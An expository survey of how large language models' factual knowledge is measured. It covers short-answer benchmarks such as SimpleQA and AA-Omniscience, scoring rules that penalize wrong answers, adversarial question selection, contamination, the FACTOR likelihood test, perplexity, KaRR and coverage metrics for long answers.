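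Later tests sampled facts by popularity. For PopQA (2023), Mallen and colleagues created about 14,000 questions from entries in Wikidata, a public database, and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. Models did worse on less popular subjects, and larger models improved mainly on the popular ones. Head-to-Tail, by Sun and colleagues, divides about 18,000 questions into three bands, from most to least popular: head, torso and tail. Accuracy again fell towards the tail.

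These results fit what Kandpal and colleagues found when they counted training documents. Researchers using a newer benchmark, WikiProfile, now attribute much of the drop in strong models' accuracy on rare facts to difficulty retrieving facts the models have stored. The earlier explanation was that models had not stored the rare facts.

### The benchmarks in use in 2025 and 2026

By 2024 the leading models scored so high on older question sets, such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions, that the results no longer separated them. That year OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). GPT-4o answered fewer than half of them correctly. *HalluLens* (2025) summarizes the criteria for including a question. It had to be hard enough to challenge frontier models and have one answer that was supported by evidence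 and would not change over time.

SimpleQA became a standard test, but it had faults. Haas and colleagues counted 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, probably written by one annotator. A model is likely to do similarly well on all of them, so they add much less information than 119 unrelated questions. A third of SimpleQA's answers were dates, and some of the reference answers were wrong.

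Haas and colleagues cut the set to 1,000 questions in steps and recorded Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score after each one. This score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keeping one question per source | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Removing near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
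| Removing sources that restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balancing topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Removing or correcting disputed answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accepting a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Removing easy questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The same model's final score is almost the same as its first, but only because two changes to the test largely cancelled out. Repairing the answer key raised the score by 4.4 points, and removing 73 questions that all the leading models had answered correctly lowered it by 2.8.

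FACTS Parametric has 2,104 questions on subjects that many users had shown an interest in. Popular subjects are easy for models, so Cheng and colleagues favored the least popular ones that still qualified. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied provisional answers using web search. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, then tried the questions without search, and the researchers kept only those that all five got wrong. People did the final checks. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each answer three times, and the grades are averaged.

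Google's Gemini helped select the questions and grades the answers, and Google's models rank first and second. The grading probably does not explain this ranking, because a panel of graders that also included models from OpenAI and xAI produced the same one. The panel did not check the effect of the selection step, which removed any question for which Gemini could not find an answer supported by Wikipedia.

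AA-Omniscience covers 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Its questions come from authoritative sources in each field. Jackson and colleagues wanted them to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. The first version had 6,000 questions. Artificial Analysis cut this to 3,000 for version 1.1, partly by removing questions that had become too easy.

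| Benchmark | Questions | Selection | Main score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | Annotators wrote questions meant to be hard for frontier models | F1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 55.1 (September 2025) |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 | Cleaned part of SimpleQA, with a preference for hard questions | F1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 55.6 (September 2025) |
| FACTS Parametric | 2,104 | Questions of interest to users that five open-weight models all failed | Percentage correct | Gemini 3 Pro, 76.4 (December 2025) |
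| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 | Expert questions from authoritative sources, minus the easiest | Percentage correct minus percentage incorrect | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 (October 2026) |

Only the last row includes the models of late 2026. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1 on October 27, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 48. A day later, Artificial Analysis (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026) ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first, when only selected users had access to that model.

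### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and each reliably knows 50 of the answers. The first model guesses on the other 50 and gets 10 right. The second declines to answer 45 of them and gets the remaining five wrong.

| | Guessing model | Abstaining model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 50 |
| Incorrect | 40 | 5 |
| Declined | 0 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
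| Accuracy on attempted questions | 60% | 90.9% |
| F1 | 60% | 64.5% |
| Correct minus incorrect | 20 | 45 |

Under plain accuracy, the guessing model scores 10 points higher than the abstaining model, but with a penalty of one point per wrong answer it scores 25 points lower. A smaller penalty can also reverse the order. If each wrong answer subtracts λ points, the guessing model scores 60 − 40λ and the abstaining model scores 50 − 5λ, so the abstaining model scores higher whenever λ is above 2/7, or about 0.29.

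The penalty also determines when a model should guess. If it has a chance p of being right, answering is worth p − λ(1 − p) points on average, and declining is worth nothing. Answering therefore pays when:

p > λ / (1 + λ)

If there is no penalty for wrong answers, a model should always answer. If the penalty is one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and if the penalty is three points, only when it is more than 75% likely. An evaluator can set the penalty, λ, according to how much harm a wrong answer would do compared with the good of a right one.

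F1 only weakly discourages guessing. If a model attempts m of n questions and gets c right, F1 is the harmonic mean of c/n and c/m, which simplifies to 2c / (n + m). Another guess raises the expected score when its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 60% should therefore guess whenever it has more than a 30% chance of being right.

The same reversal happens with real models. On FACTS Parametric, OpenAI's o3 had an accuracy of 57.0% and GPT-5 had 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions and o3 only 1.9%, so GPT-5 had the higher accuracy on attempted questions (64.3% to 58.2%) and a slightly higher F1. The 1.3-point gap in overall accuracy is smaller than the margin of error of about two points on each score, while the 6.1-point gap on attempted questions is much larger.

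GPT-5 may well know more than o3 despite its lower accuracy. If a model had to answer every question, its accuracy could not be lower than it is now. It would probably not be higher than its accuracy on attempted questions, assuming that the model declines the questions it is less likely to get right. That range is 57.0% to 58.2% for o3 and 55.7% to 64.3% for GPT-5. For GPT-5 mini, which declined two thirds of the questions, the range is 16.0% to 49.6%. GPT-5 mini ranks 14th of 15 models on accuracy and 7th on accuracy on attempted questions, but neither rank is good evidence of how much it knows.

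AA-Omniscience charges one point for a wrong answer, and its prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident. The score is:

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Partial answers and refusals count as zero. In the first results, from November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% but the highest score, 4.8, because it gave fewer wrong answers. Only three models scored above zero.

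Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard has a similar split at the top. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a score of only 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54. Its accuracy can be worked out from its hallucination rate, the share of questions not answered correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or a refusal. If A is accuracy, h the hallucination rate and S the score divided by 100, then S = A − h(1 − A), which gives:

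A = (S + h) / (1 + h)

A rate of 11% implies that Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly, and left more than a third unanswered or partly answered. Fable 5.1 therefore gave about nine more correct answers per hundred questions than Carbon, and about 17 more incorrect ones. Carbon is the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

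The hallucination rate is easy to misread on its own because it can rise when a model improves. A model with 50 correct answers, 10 wrong answers and 40 refusals has a rate of 10 out of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline and nothing else changes, its rate rises to 10 out of 30, or 33%.

When a test penalizes wrong answers, a model that declines every question can outrank models that try to answer. It would have scored zero in the first AA-Omniscience results, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models. Jackson and colleagues point out that every model actually attempted at least 42% of the questions. The score still depends on both what a model knows and how willing it is to answer, so an evaluator who wants to measure knowledge should also run the test with a prompt that asks for a best guess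 every time.

### What a "broad" test covers

Each of these benchmarks covers only the facts that its sampling rule selects, though developers often describe the benchmarks as broad. FACTS Parametric includes only facts that users ask about and that Wikipedia supports. AA-Omniscience's fields account for 44% of US wages, and its questions lean towards recent professional knowledge. SimpleQA Verified leaves out questions whose sources restrict AI crawlers, which removed 30% of the questions remaining at that step. Haas and colleagues did this to respect publishers' wishes, but it probably also removed some facts that models had less chance to learn.

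The choice of which population of facts to test can greatly change how two models compare. GPT-5 was much more accurate than Claude 4.1 Opus on FACTS Parametric (55.7% to 33.2%), but only slightly more accurate on the first version of AA-Omniscience (39% to 36%). The subject matter may not explain all of this difference, since the two tests also use different prompts and may let the models reason for different lengths of time. But someone choosing a model for legal or medical work would learn little from the FACTS Parametric scores.

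Ghosh and colleagues object that all tests of this kind suffer from availability bias. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't reduce that bias. Jackson and colleagues found that a model's score hardly changes when they run the same questions ten times. This rules out noise between runs, but it doesn't show how the model would do on a different selection of facts.

### Questions that earlier models failed

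Developers often keep only the questions that existing models get wrong, a practice called adversarial selection. This leaves room for future models to improve and saves the cost of asking questions that every model can answer. But the score no longer estimates how much of a domain a model knows.

Suppose developers have 1,000 questions about a domain, and a filter model answers 700 correctly. They keep the 300 it failed and use them to test two new models, C and D.

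| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among the 700 discarded questions | 630 | 560 |
| Correct among the 300 kept questions | 120 | 190 |
| Accuracy in the whole domain | 75% | 75% |
| Score on the benchmark | 40% | 63% |

C and D know the same amount, but D scores 23 points higher because it shares fewer mistakes with the filter model. The benchmark measures how often a new model correctly answers questions that the filter model got wrong. Estimating accuracy in the whole domain would also require testing the new models on a sample of the discarded questions.

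The filter model got all 300 of these questions wrong, but its answers vary a little between runs, so it would get some right on a second attempt. That small rise above zero would reflect only bad luck the first time. For the same reason, a slightly updated version of the filter model can seem to have learned facts that the original already knew.

Cheng and colleagues filtered questions with open-weight models to avoid directly penalizing any of the commercial models they compared. This is a sensible precaution, but a commercial model could still be at a disadvantage if its training data resembled that of one of the five open-weight models. Haas and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which at least spreads the disadvantage over three developers. Their last filtering step was also milder, dropping only questions that all the models had answered correctly.

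Adversarial selection also raises the share of questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, and the question is kept. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key and the filter model fails 30% of the other 970. The filter keeps 291 sound questions and nearly all of the 30 bad ones, so the share of bad questions rises from 3% to about 9%. A model with perfect knowledge would then score about 91%. This is a good reason to have people verify the answers after filtering, as Cheng and colleagues did.

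Such benchmarks are still useful for comparing models. If one model scores 76% and another 30% on the same hard questions, the first very probably knows more of that kind of fact. But we can't conclude that the second model knows only 30% of what people ask about, because the test excluded every question that any of five weaker models could answer.

### Contamination and saturation

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions and answers are in a model's training data. Contamination is harder to define for tests of factual knowledge than for mathematics problems, because a model is supposed to learn facts in training. Cheng and colleagues required Wikipedia support because most models have probably trained on Wikipedia. But if a model has seen the test itself, or a developer has added training text about the facts in the test, the model could get every Colombian founding date right and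 know no more than before about the rest of Colombia. Its score would then no longer indicate how well it knows facts outside the sample.

The usual remedy is to keep some questions private. Half of the questions in FACTS Parametric are private, and the data science platform Kaggle runs the tests so that developers do not need to see them. However, an evaluator who tests a commercial model usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers, which limits how secret they can be.

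For version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis replaced the 600 public questions with new ones. Across 86 models, scores on the new public questions and the private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. This is weaker evidence against contamination than it looks, because the company chose the new public questions so that scores on them would match scores on the private ones, and the new questions had only just been released. The comparison will be more useful for future models. If one scores much higher on the public questions than on the private ones, contamination is a likely reason.

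A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Scores can rise quickly even on hard tests. The highest accuracy on the original AA-Omniscience was 39% at its launch, and Artificial Analysis later recorded 56% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. For version 1.1, the company removed the saturated questions and added new ones. Models scored two points lower on average but only 0.6 points lower at the median, so a minority of models must have dropped by considerably more. The company attributes the drop to the change in questions and warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

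This remedy for saturation again uses adversarial selection, this time on a benchmark already in use. Each round removes facts that models have learned, so a model can know more every year and still get the same score. To track progress over time, an evaluator could also keep a random sample of the original population, never filter it by difficulty, and report the score on it alongside the score on the harder set. Even if the score on the random sample eventually approached 100%, it would still estimate how much of that population the model knows.

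## Comparing the likelihood of true and false sentences from a corpus

FACTOR tests facts in running text, where a model would normally state them, rather than in separate quiz questions. The model receives the opening of a document and assigns a likelihood to four versions of the next sentence, only one of which is true. It passes if the true version gets the highest likelihood. The evaluator can choose which facts to test instead of waiting for the model to bring them up, and nobody has to grade an answer. Muhlgay and colleagues designed the test in response to methods such as FActScore, which mostly check the facts a model tends to state.

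### Building an item

A program first picks one sentence from each document, skipping headlines and sentences of fewer than ten words. The text before that sentence is the prefix. In one Wikipedia passage, the prefix is about Donne, who became the first Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands in 1982. The true sentence is "After completing his term, he became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985." Because each document supplies exactly one sentence, an article about an obscure person counts as much as one about a famous person.

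InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, then writes false versions of the sentence, using a separate prompt for each of five types of error.

| Type of error | What changes | Donne example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Who or what the sentence is about | He became the Queen's Representative again |
| Predicate | The verb | He "declined the position of" Chief Justice |
| Circumstance | Time, place or manner | 1987 instead of 1985 |
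| Coreference | Whom a pronoun refers to | "She" and "her" instead of "he" and "his" |
| Link | How two events connect | "Before completing his term" |

InstructGPT has to name each edit before it writes out the new sentence, which keeps the edits small.

The program then filters the new sentences in two steps. First, a classifier trained to detect contradictions compares each sentence with the original, and the program keeps the sentence only if the classifier's probability of a contradiction is above 0.6. The threshold is 0.3 for pronoun errors, because 0.6 removed 87.5% of them. Second, the program uses GPT-2 Small, an early language model, to remove clumsy sentences, those with a mean log-probability per token more than 0.2 below the original's. It then selects three of the remaining false sentences, each with a different type of error if possible.

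Muhlgay and colleagues checked by hand 414 sentences from the Wikipedia items that were meant to be false. Of these, 97.6% were false and 94.0% were fluent, but only 87.4% were self-consistent. A model can reject the other 12.6% by logic alone. For example, it can rule out a couple marrying in 2010 and divorcing in 2009 without knowing who they are.

### Scoring an item

For a prefix t and a possible next sentence c with |c| tokens, the score is the mean log-probability per token:

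score(c) = log p(c | t) / |c|

The model gets an item right if the true sentence has the highest score of the four. Its FACTOR accuracy is the share of items it gets right, and choosing at random would give 25%.

The table shows how this might work for Donne. The numbers are invented, and so is the version about Fiji, which is included because it is shorter. Log-probabilities are negative, and values closer to zero mean a higher likelihood.

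| Next sentence | Tokens | Total log-probability | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| He became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985 (true) | 20 | −30.0 | −1.50 |
| The same, but in 1987 | 20 | −31.0 | −1.55 |
| He declined the position | 23 | −36.8 | −1.60 |
| He became Chief Justice of Fiji in 1985 | 16 | −27.2 | −1.70 |

Every extra token lowers the total, so ranking by total favors short sentences. The Fiji sentence would rank first by this measure, with a likelihood about 16 times that of the true one. Dividing each total by the sentence's number of tokens ranks the true sentence first.

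Normalizing by length can also cause mistakes, because it favors sentences padded with predictable words. After "declined the", the words "position of" are easy to predict. If the third sentence had a total of −33.4, its mean would be −1.45 and it would score higher than the true sentence, despite being about 30 times less likely under the model. Keeping the false sentences close to the original limits both problems. On average, they are about two edits away in the Wikipedia and news items and four edits away in the expert ones.

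### What the models of 2023 scored

Muhlgay and colleagues built three datasets and tested 17 open models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with up to 66 billion parameters.

| | Wiki-FACTOR | News-FACTOR | Expert-FACTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Wikipedia articles | Reuters articles | Long answers to experts' questions |
| Items | 2,994 | 1,036 | 236 |
| Best model | GPT-NeoX-20B | OPT-66B | OPT-30B |
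| Best score | 58.0% | 68.1% | 55.9% |

These scores were well above chance but still low, and are now only of historical interest. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family. The GPT-Neo family did best on Wikipedia and the OPT family on news, probably because their training data differed. The expert set is too small to distinguish similar models, since a score of 55.9% on 236 items has a margin of error of about six points.

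None of the models had trained on the test documents, but they may have learned the facts from other documents, or the prefix may have given the answer away. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) includes an example of a prefix that gives the answer away. It explains that "Telegraph Act" is a stock title for British laws on telegraphy, and the model has to decide whether such a law was called a "Telegraph Bill" or a "Wireless Bill" on its way through Parliament. Someone who had never heard of these laws could answer correctly. Muhlgay and colleagues suspect that helpful prefixes explain the higher scores on news. A FACTOR score therefore partly measures how well a model uses context. Short questions with no context mostly avoid this problem.

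### Perplexity as a measure of factuality

Before FACTOR, researchers often used perplexity as a rough measure of factuality, especially for models with a search component. It is calculated from the same quantity as the FACTOR score:

perplexity = exp(−mean log-probability per token)

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In the Donne example, the true sentence has a perplexity of about 4.5 and the 1987 version about 4.7. FACTOR's rule amounts to picking the version with the lowest perplexity. Unlike perplexity on a corpus, which involves only the original text, FACTOR compares the original with false alternatives.

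Most tokens in a sentence carry no fact that the model could get wrong. If one token in a 20-token sentence carries the fact, doubling its probability lowers the sentence's perplexity by about 3.4%. Raising the probability of each of the other 19 tokens by less than 4% has the same effect. A model can therefore lower its perplexity by predicting style and grammar slightly better.

Muhlgay and colleagues found that models with better perplexity usually had better FACTOR accuracy, but not always. On Wikipedia text, GPT-J-6B had a slightly better perplexity than OPT-66B (7.4 against 7.6) but a clearly lower FACTOR accuracy (53.5% against 57.7%). In their other, much weaker example, GPT-Neo-2.7B had a better perplexity than OPT-2.7B but a lower accuracy (46.3% against 46.6%), a difference well within the margin of error.

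They also gave the models a simple search tool that fetched Wikipedia passages as the text went on, excluding the test documents. This raised accuracy on Wiki-FACTOR for every GPT-Neo and OPT model they tried it on. The relative gains were smaller than the perplexity gains earlier work had reported for the same search method on another set of Wikipedia text, so part of the improvement in perplexity may have had little to do with facts.

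Later work mostly supports the warning about perplexity. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about a broad class of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. If such a model predicts one sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence with very low perplexity that it predicts wrongly. The paper also shows that choosing between models by perplexity does not always select the more accurate one.

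*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch in generated text. Models fine-tuned with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can learn from any single record, often wrote text with lower perplexity than an ordinary model did, but their average FActScores were lower.

Perplexity is more informative when it is measured only on the answer. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a study of little-known facts on which sources disagree, Qwen3.6-27B gave fewer complete answers and failed more often on questions where the correct answer had a higher perplexity. This fits the arithmetic above, since a short answer contains few tokens unrelated to the fact. However, the result compares the difficulty of questions for one model, so it doesn't show that perplexity can rank different models.

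### Does ranking a true sentence first predict writing it?

FACTOR does not require a model to generate text. To test whether FACTOR scores are related to the accuracy of generated text, Muhlgay and colleagues compared GPT-J-6B and OPT-66B, the pair with similar perplexity but different FACTOR accuracy. They took a true sentence and one of its false versions, and gave each model the text up to the point where the two sentences first differ. For the false version in which Donne declines the post, that point comes just after "After completing his term, he". Annotators then judged whether the model's continuation stated the target fact correctly, incorrectly or not at all.

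For each model, the researchers used 100 pairs in which it had given the true sentence the higher score and 100 in which it had not. They used three continuations per pair, 1,200 in total, and discarded 14.5% of them, for example because the text was badly formed.

| | GPT-J-6B | OPT-66B |
|---|---|---|
| True, where the model had ranked the pair correctly | 30.0% | 46.6% |
| True, where it had ranked the pair wrongly | 10.5% | 4.6% |
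| True, weighted by how common each case is | 24.8% | 38.8% |
| Continuations that never touched the fact | 59.5% | 54.3% |

The first three rows leave out continuations that never touched the fact.

Within each model, ranking a fact correctly is clearly linked to stating it correctly. OPT-66B was about ten times as likely to state a fact correctly if it had ranked that fact correctly. The percentages are rough because each is based on only about 100 to 130 relevant continuations, but a 42-point gap is far too large to be noise.

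But ranking a true sentence first is much easier than producing it. Even on the facts it had ranked correctly, OPT-66B was wrong in more than half of the relevant continuations. In a ranking test, the true sentence only has to be more likely than each of the false alternatives in the test. Suppose a model gives the correct year a probability of 15% and three wrong years 10%, 8% and 5%. It passes the test, but if it samples a year when writing, it will be wrong 85% of the time. FACTOR accuracy therefore doesn't estimate how often a model's statements are true, even for the facts in the test.

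The comparison between the two models is weaker evidence. OPT-66B scored higher on FACTOR and also wrote more true statements, which Muhlgay and colleagues take as a sign that FACTOR is a better guide than perplexity. But with only two models, many other measures would have given the same ranking, including model size, since OPT-66B has 11 times as many parameters.

The annotation figures also imply that both models ranked about four pairs in five correctly. Nearly all of the 14-point gap in true statements therefore comes from how the models wrote about facts they ranked correctly. A pairwise ranking score would have missed most of that difference. The full test is harder because the true sentence has to rank above three alternatives, but it still doesn't measure by how much.

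More than half of the continuations did not address the target fact, even though the text had led up to it. Muhlgay and colleagues see this as a limitation of sampling, and it is a serious one for testing particular facts. At these rates, an evaluator needs more than two continuations on average to get one relevant statement, even when the prefix stops right before the fact. The problem is smaller for today's chatbots, because an evaluator can ask them about the fact directly.

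Muhlgay and colleagues call FACTOR and sampling complementary because FACTOR, unlike sampling, controls which facts it tests. Their experiment also shows that a model can rank a fact correctly and still get it wrong when writing, which is another reason to consider the two approaches complementary.

### What later users of FACTOR found

Most later studies have used FACTOR to test ways of making models more accurate without retraining them. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) relies on the observation that factual knowledge tends to emerge in a network's later layers. When a model completes a sentence about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer, while the correct answer, "Olympia", becomes more probable in the later ones. DoLa compares the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer and favors tokens whose probability has grown.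 It raised LLaMA-7B's score on Wiki-FACTOR from 58.6% to 62.2% and LLaMA-65B's from 72.2% to 72.4%. *SH2* (2024), which puts extra text before the input, raised LLaMA2-7B's score from 58.7% to 64.1%.

Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, tested DoLa on more models.

| Model | Wiki-FACTOR | With DoLa | News-FACTOR | With DoLa |
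|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 58.3% | 62.1% | 58.2% | 61.7% |
| LLaMA-65B | 72.1% | 70.4% | 62.8% | 63.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.6% | 64.6% | 75.9% | 75.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 63.9% | 67.4% | 75.6% | 75.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52.4% | 40.4% | 67.7% | 46.5% |

For LLaMA-65B, DoLa now lowered the Wikipedia score slightly, possibly because Sakai and colleagues ran the model at reduced numerical precision. For Gemma-2-2B, it lowered the score by 12 points on Wikipedia and 21 on news. The model's parameters stay the same in all of these comparisons, so a change in score can't mean that the model has gained or lost stored facts. FACTOR measures which facts the model's probabilities favor, and this depends on how those probabilities are calculated. Sakai and colleagues note that they have not yet tested their own variants of DoLa on freely written text.

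Oddly, the table also shows Mistral-7B scoring 13 points higher than LLaMA-65B on news but more than 11 points lower on Wikipedia. Some newer models may have trained on the news articles or on other reports of the same events. A model that trained on the exact true sentence can score well just by having memorized the wording. OPT-66B reached 68.1% without having trained on the articles, so memorization is probably not the whole explanation.

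A method can raise a model's accuracy on one fixed test set and lower it on another, so results from a single set can be misleading. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024) compared several methods on LLaMA-7B, including inference-time intervention, which shifts a model's internal activations towards truthful answers. The intervention raised accuracy from 23.6% to 34.6% on one version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but lowered it from 58.6% to 43.8% on Wiki-FACTOR.

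Wu and colleagues used FACTOR on retrievers, the models that search systems use to find relevant text. Developers had fine-tuned these retrievers from ordinary language models. The original models typically scored 60–70%, while the retrievers scored 25–35%, close to chance. Wu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for search makes a model lose factual knowledge. But they scored the retrievers by how similar each sentence was to the prefix, because retrievers don't assign likelihoods. The four sentences differ by only a word or two, so all are about equally similar to the prefix. The drop shows that similarity is a poor way to identify the true sentence, but the retrievers may still store the facts in their parameters.

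### KaRR and the problem of wording

FACTOR tests each fact in a single wording, so an unusual phrase in the true sentence can cost a model the item. In 2023, Dong, Xu and colleagues, in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, introduced KaRR, which combines likelihoods across many wordings. It represents a fact as a subject s, a relation r and an object o, such as Shakespeare, occupation and playwright. It then calculates two ratios:

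KaRR_r = P(o | s, r) / P(o | s)

KaRR_s = P(o | s, r) / P(o | r)

The first ratio measures how much more likely "playwright" is when the text about Shakespeare concerns his occupation rather than something else. The second measures how much more likely it is when the text is about Shakespeare rather than another person. Each probability combines different phrasings and names, so "Swan of Avon" counts as Shakespeare and "dramatist" as playwright. The KaRR score for the fact is the geometric mean of the two ratios, √(KaRR_r × KaRR_s).

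Suppose a model gives "playwright" a probability of 0.30 as Shakespeare's occupation, 0.01 in text about Shakespeare in general and 0.003 as the occupation of people in general. The ratios of the first probability to the other two are 30 and 100, and their geometric mean is about 55. Now suppose the model gives "America" a probability of 0.30 as a particular person's birthplace, 0.02 in text about that person in general and 0.25 as the birthplace of people in general. The ratios are 15 and 1.2, and their geometric mean is about 4. Both answers have the same probability, but KaRR scores the second lower because the model gives "America" a similar probability when the person isn't specified.

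Dong and colleagues count a fact as known if its score is above 22. They tested 20 models on 10,691 facts covering 600 relations, with about six phrasings per relation. The share of known facts ranged from 3.2% for T5-large to 23.1% for OPT-175B.

To check the method, annotators wrote their own prompts for 410 facts and judged GPT2-XL's answers. KaRR's agreement with these judgments, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for identical order, 0 for no relation), was 0.43, compared with 0.32 for a plain average of probabilities over several prompts and 0.17 for a version of LAMA that checked only the model's top answer. KaRR also rarely counted guesses as knowledge. When common but wrong objects replaced the correct ones, it counted 1.9% of the false facts as known.

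KaRR therefore allows for wording and lucky guesses better than the simpler methods do, although a τ of 0.43 still leaves a lot of disagreement with people. Another weakness is that Dong and colleagues set the threshold of 22 so that the share of known facts matched human judgments of GPT2-XL, then used it for every model. A model that spreads its probability more widely could fall below the threshold on facts it would usually state correctly, which makes the results for fine-tuned models hard to interpret. LLaMA-13B scored 13.9%, while two chatbots built from it, Alpaca and Vicuna, scored 8.2% and 19.5%. Dong and colleagues suggest that Vicuna gained knowledge from training on a stronger model's answers, but its fine-tuning may only have made stored facts easier to elicit.

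### Which models these methods suit

FACTOR and KaRR both need the probabilities that a model gives to text chosen by the evaluator. These probabilities aren't available for many commercial models, including many of the most widely used ones, so both methods mostly work on open-weight models.

Comparing likelihoods works better for base models, which have only gone through pretraining, than for chat models. Base models are trained to continue documents, which is the task FACTOR sets. For a chat model, a Wikipedia sentence may be an unlikely response even when the model knows the fact. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) reports that likelihoods separate plausible from implausible sentences in both kinds of model, but that instruction tuning can make likelihoods less sensitive to the difference.

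Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, measured a similar effect with true and false statements, using 12 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with up to 14 billion parameters. They report the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so guessing would give 0.5. For English statements, plain likelihood reached only about 0.72. In this test, a false statement in common words could easily score higher than a true one in rare words. FACTOR avoids part of this problem by comparing nearly identical sentences.

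Srey and colleagues get around this by comparing the same statement's likelihood after an introduction describing it as true and after one describing it as false, which largely cancels out the effect of rare words. This raised the English figure to 0.78. Across all eight languages, the method reached 0.74 for base models, but only 0.65 for instruction-tuned models with the formatting they use in chat. In Hindi, it averaged 0.58. An evaluator who uses this method to compare a base model with a chat model, or one language with another, could therefore mistake a weaker likelihood signal for missing knowledge.

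## Asking the model for everything it knows and estimating what it leaves out

Muhlgay and colleagues built FACTOR because freely written text mostly tests the facts that a model tends to state. Other researchers have the opposite complaint, that a test built from chosen facts covers only what its designers thought to ask about. They call this availability bias, a term from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described in 1973 how people judge something to be common when examples come easily to mind. Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026) point out in *GPTKB Studio* that a benchmark can't reveal a model's beliefs on subjects its designers never thought of, even if the model has a million such beliefs.

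Random sampling only partly solves this problem. The evaluator who drew her facts at random from an encyclopedia of botanists avoided picking only the ones she remembered, but she still chose the encyclopedia and the kinds of fact. No sample from that encyclopedia could reveal that a model believes in a botanist who never existed. These limits matter when someone uses the score to describe what the model knows in general.

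The alternative is to ask the model for everything it knows. The evaluator then needs a way to tell how much the model left out.

### Coverage against a reference list

The simplest way to estimate what an answer leaves out is to check it against a list of facts it could have included. Suppose the encyclopedia page about Ada Lindqvist contains 14 facts, and the model's biography states seven of them correctly. The biography's precision was 70%, and its coverage of the page is 50%. Unlike the recall in F1@K, this comparison also shows which facts are missing.

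To build the list, a program usually searches for documents relevant to the prompt, and a language model extracts facts from them. *VeriFact* (2025) introduced FactRBench, a benchmark of 1,096 real-world prompts with reference facts and the evidence needed to check an answer.

In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of finding what an answer omits. They wanted a method that works for any prompt with suitable source texts. The first method splits the answer and the sources into claims and tests which claims follow from which. The second generates questions from the texts, answers them once from the sources and once from the model's answer, and compares the results. The third gives a language model all the texts and asks it to list what the answer covers and misses. The researchers checked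 50 outputs of each method by hand and found 48% fully correct for the first, 66% for the second and 88% for the third.

The simple method did best, but its reliability depended more on which language model did the judging than the question method's did. The two methods also give different coverage levels. Answers by gpt-oss-120b to questions from Reddit averaged 71% under the question method and 83% under the simple one. The models in this test were given the source texts, so the figures measure how fully they use documents, not their parametric knowledge.

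A plain list treats a birthplace and a minor prize alike. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, have a language model rate each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the prompt and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. They rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combine them:

importance = α × relevance + β × salience

weighted coverage = importance of the covered facts / importance of all the facts on the list

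The evaluator chooses α and β. If the seven facts in Lindqvist's biography are on average twice as important as the seven missing ones, weighted coverage is 14/21, or 67%. The importance weights play the same role as w(f) in the fixed-set score, except that a language model assigns them. The six models that Jafari and colleagues tested covered the few most important facts better than the full list.

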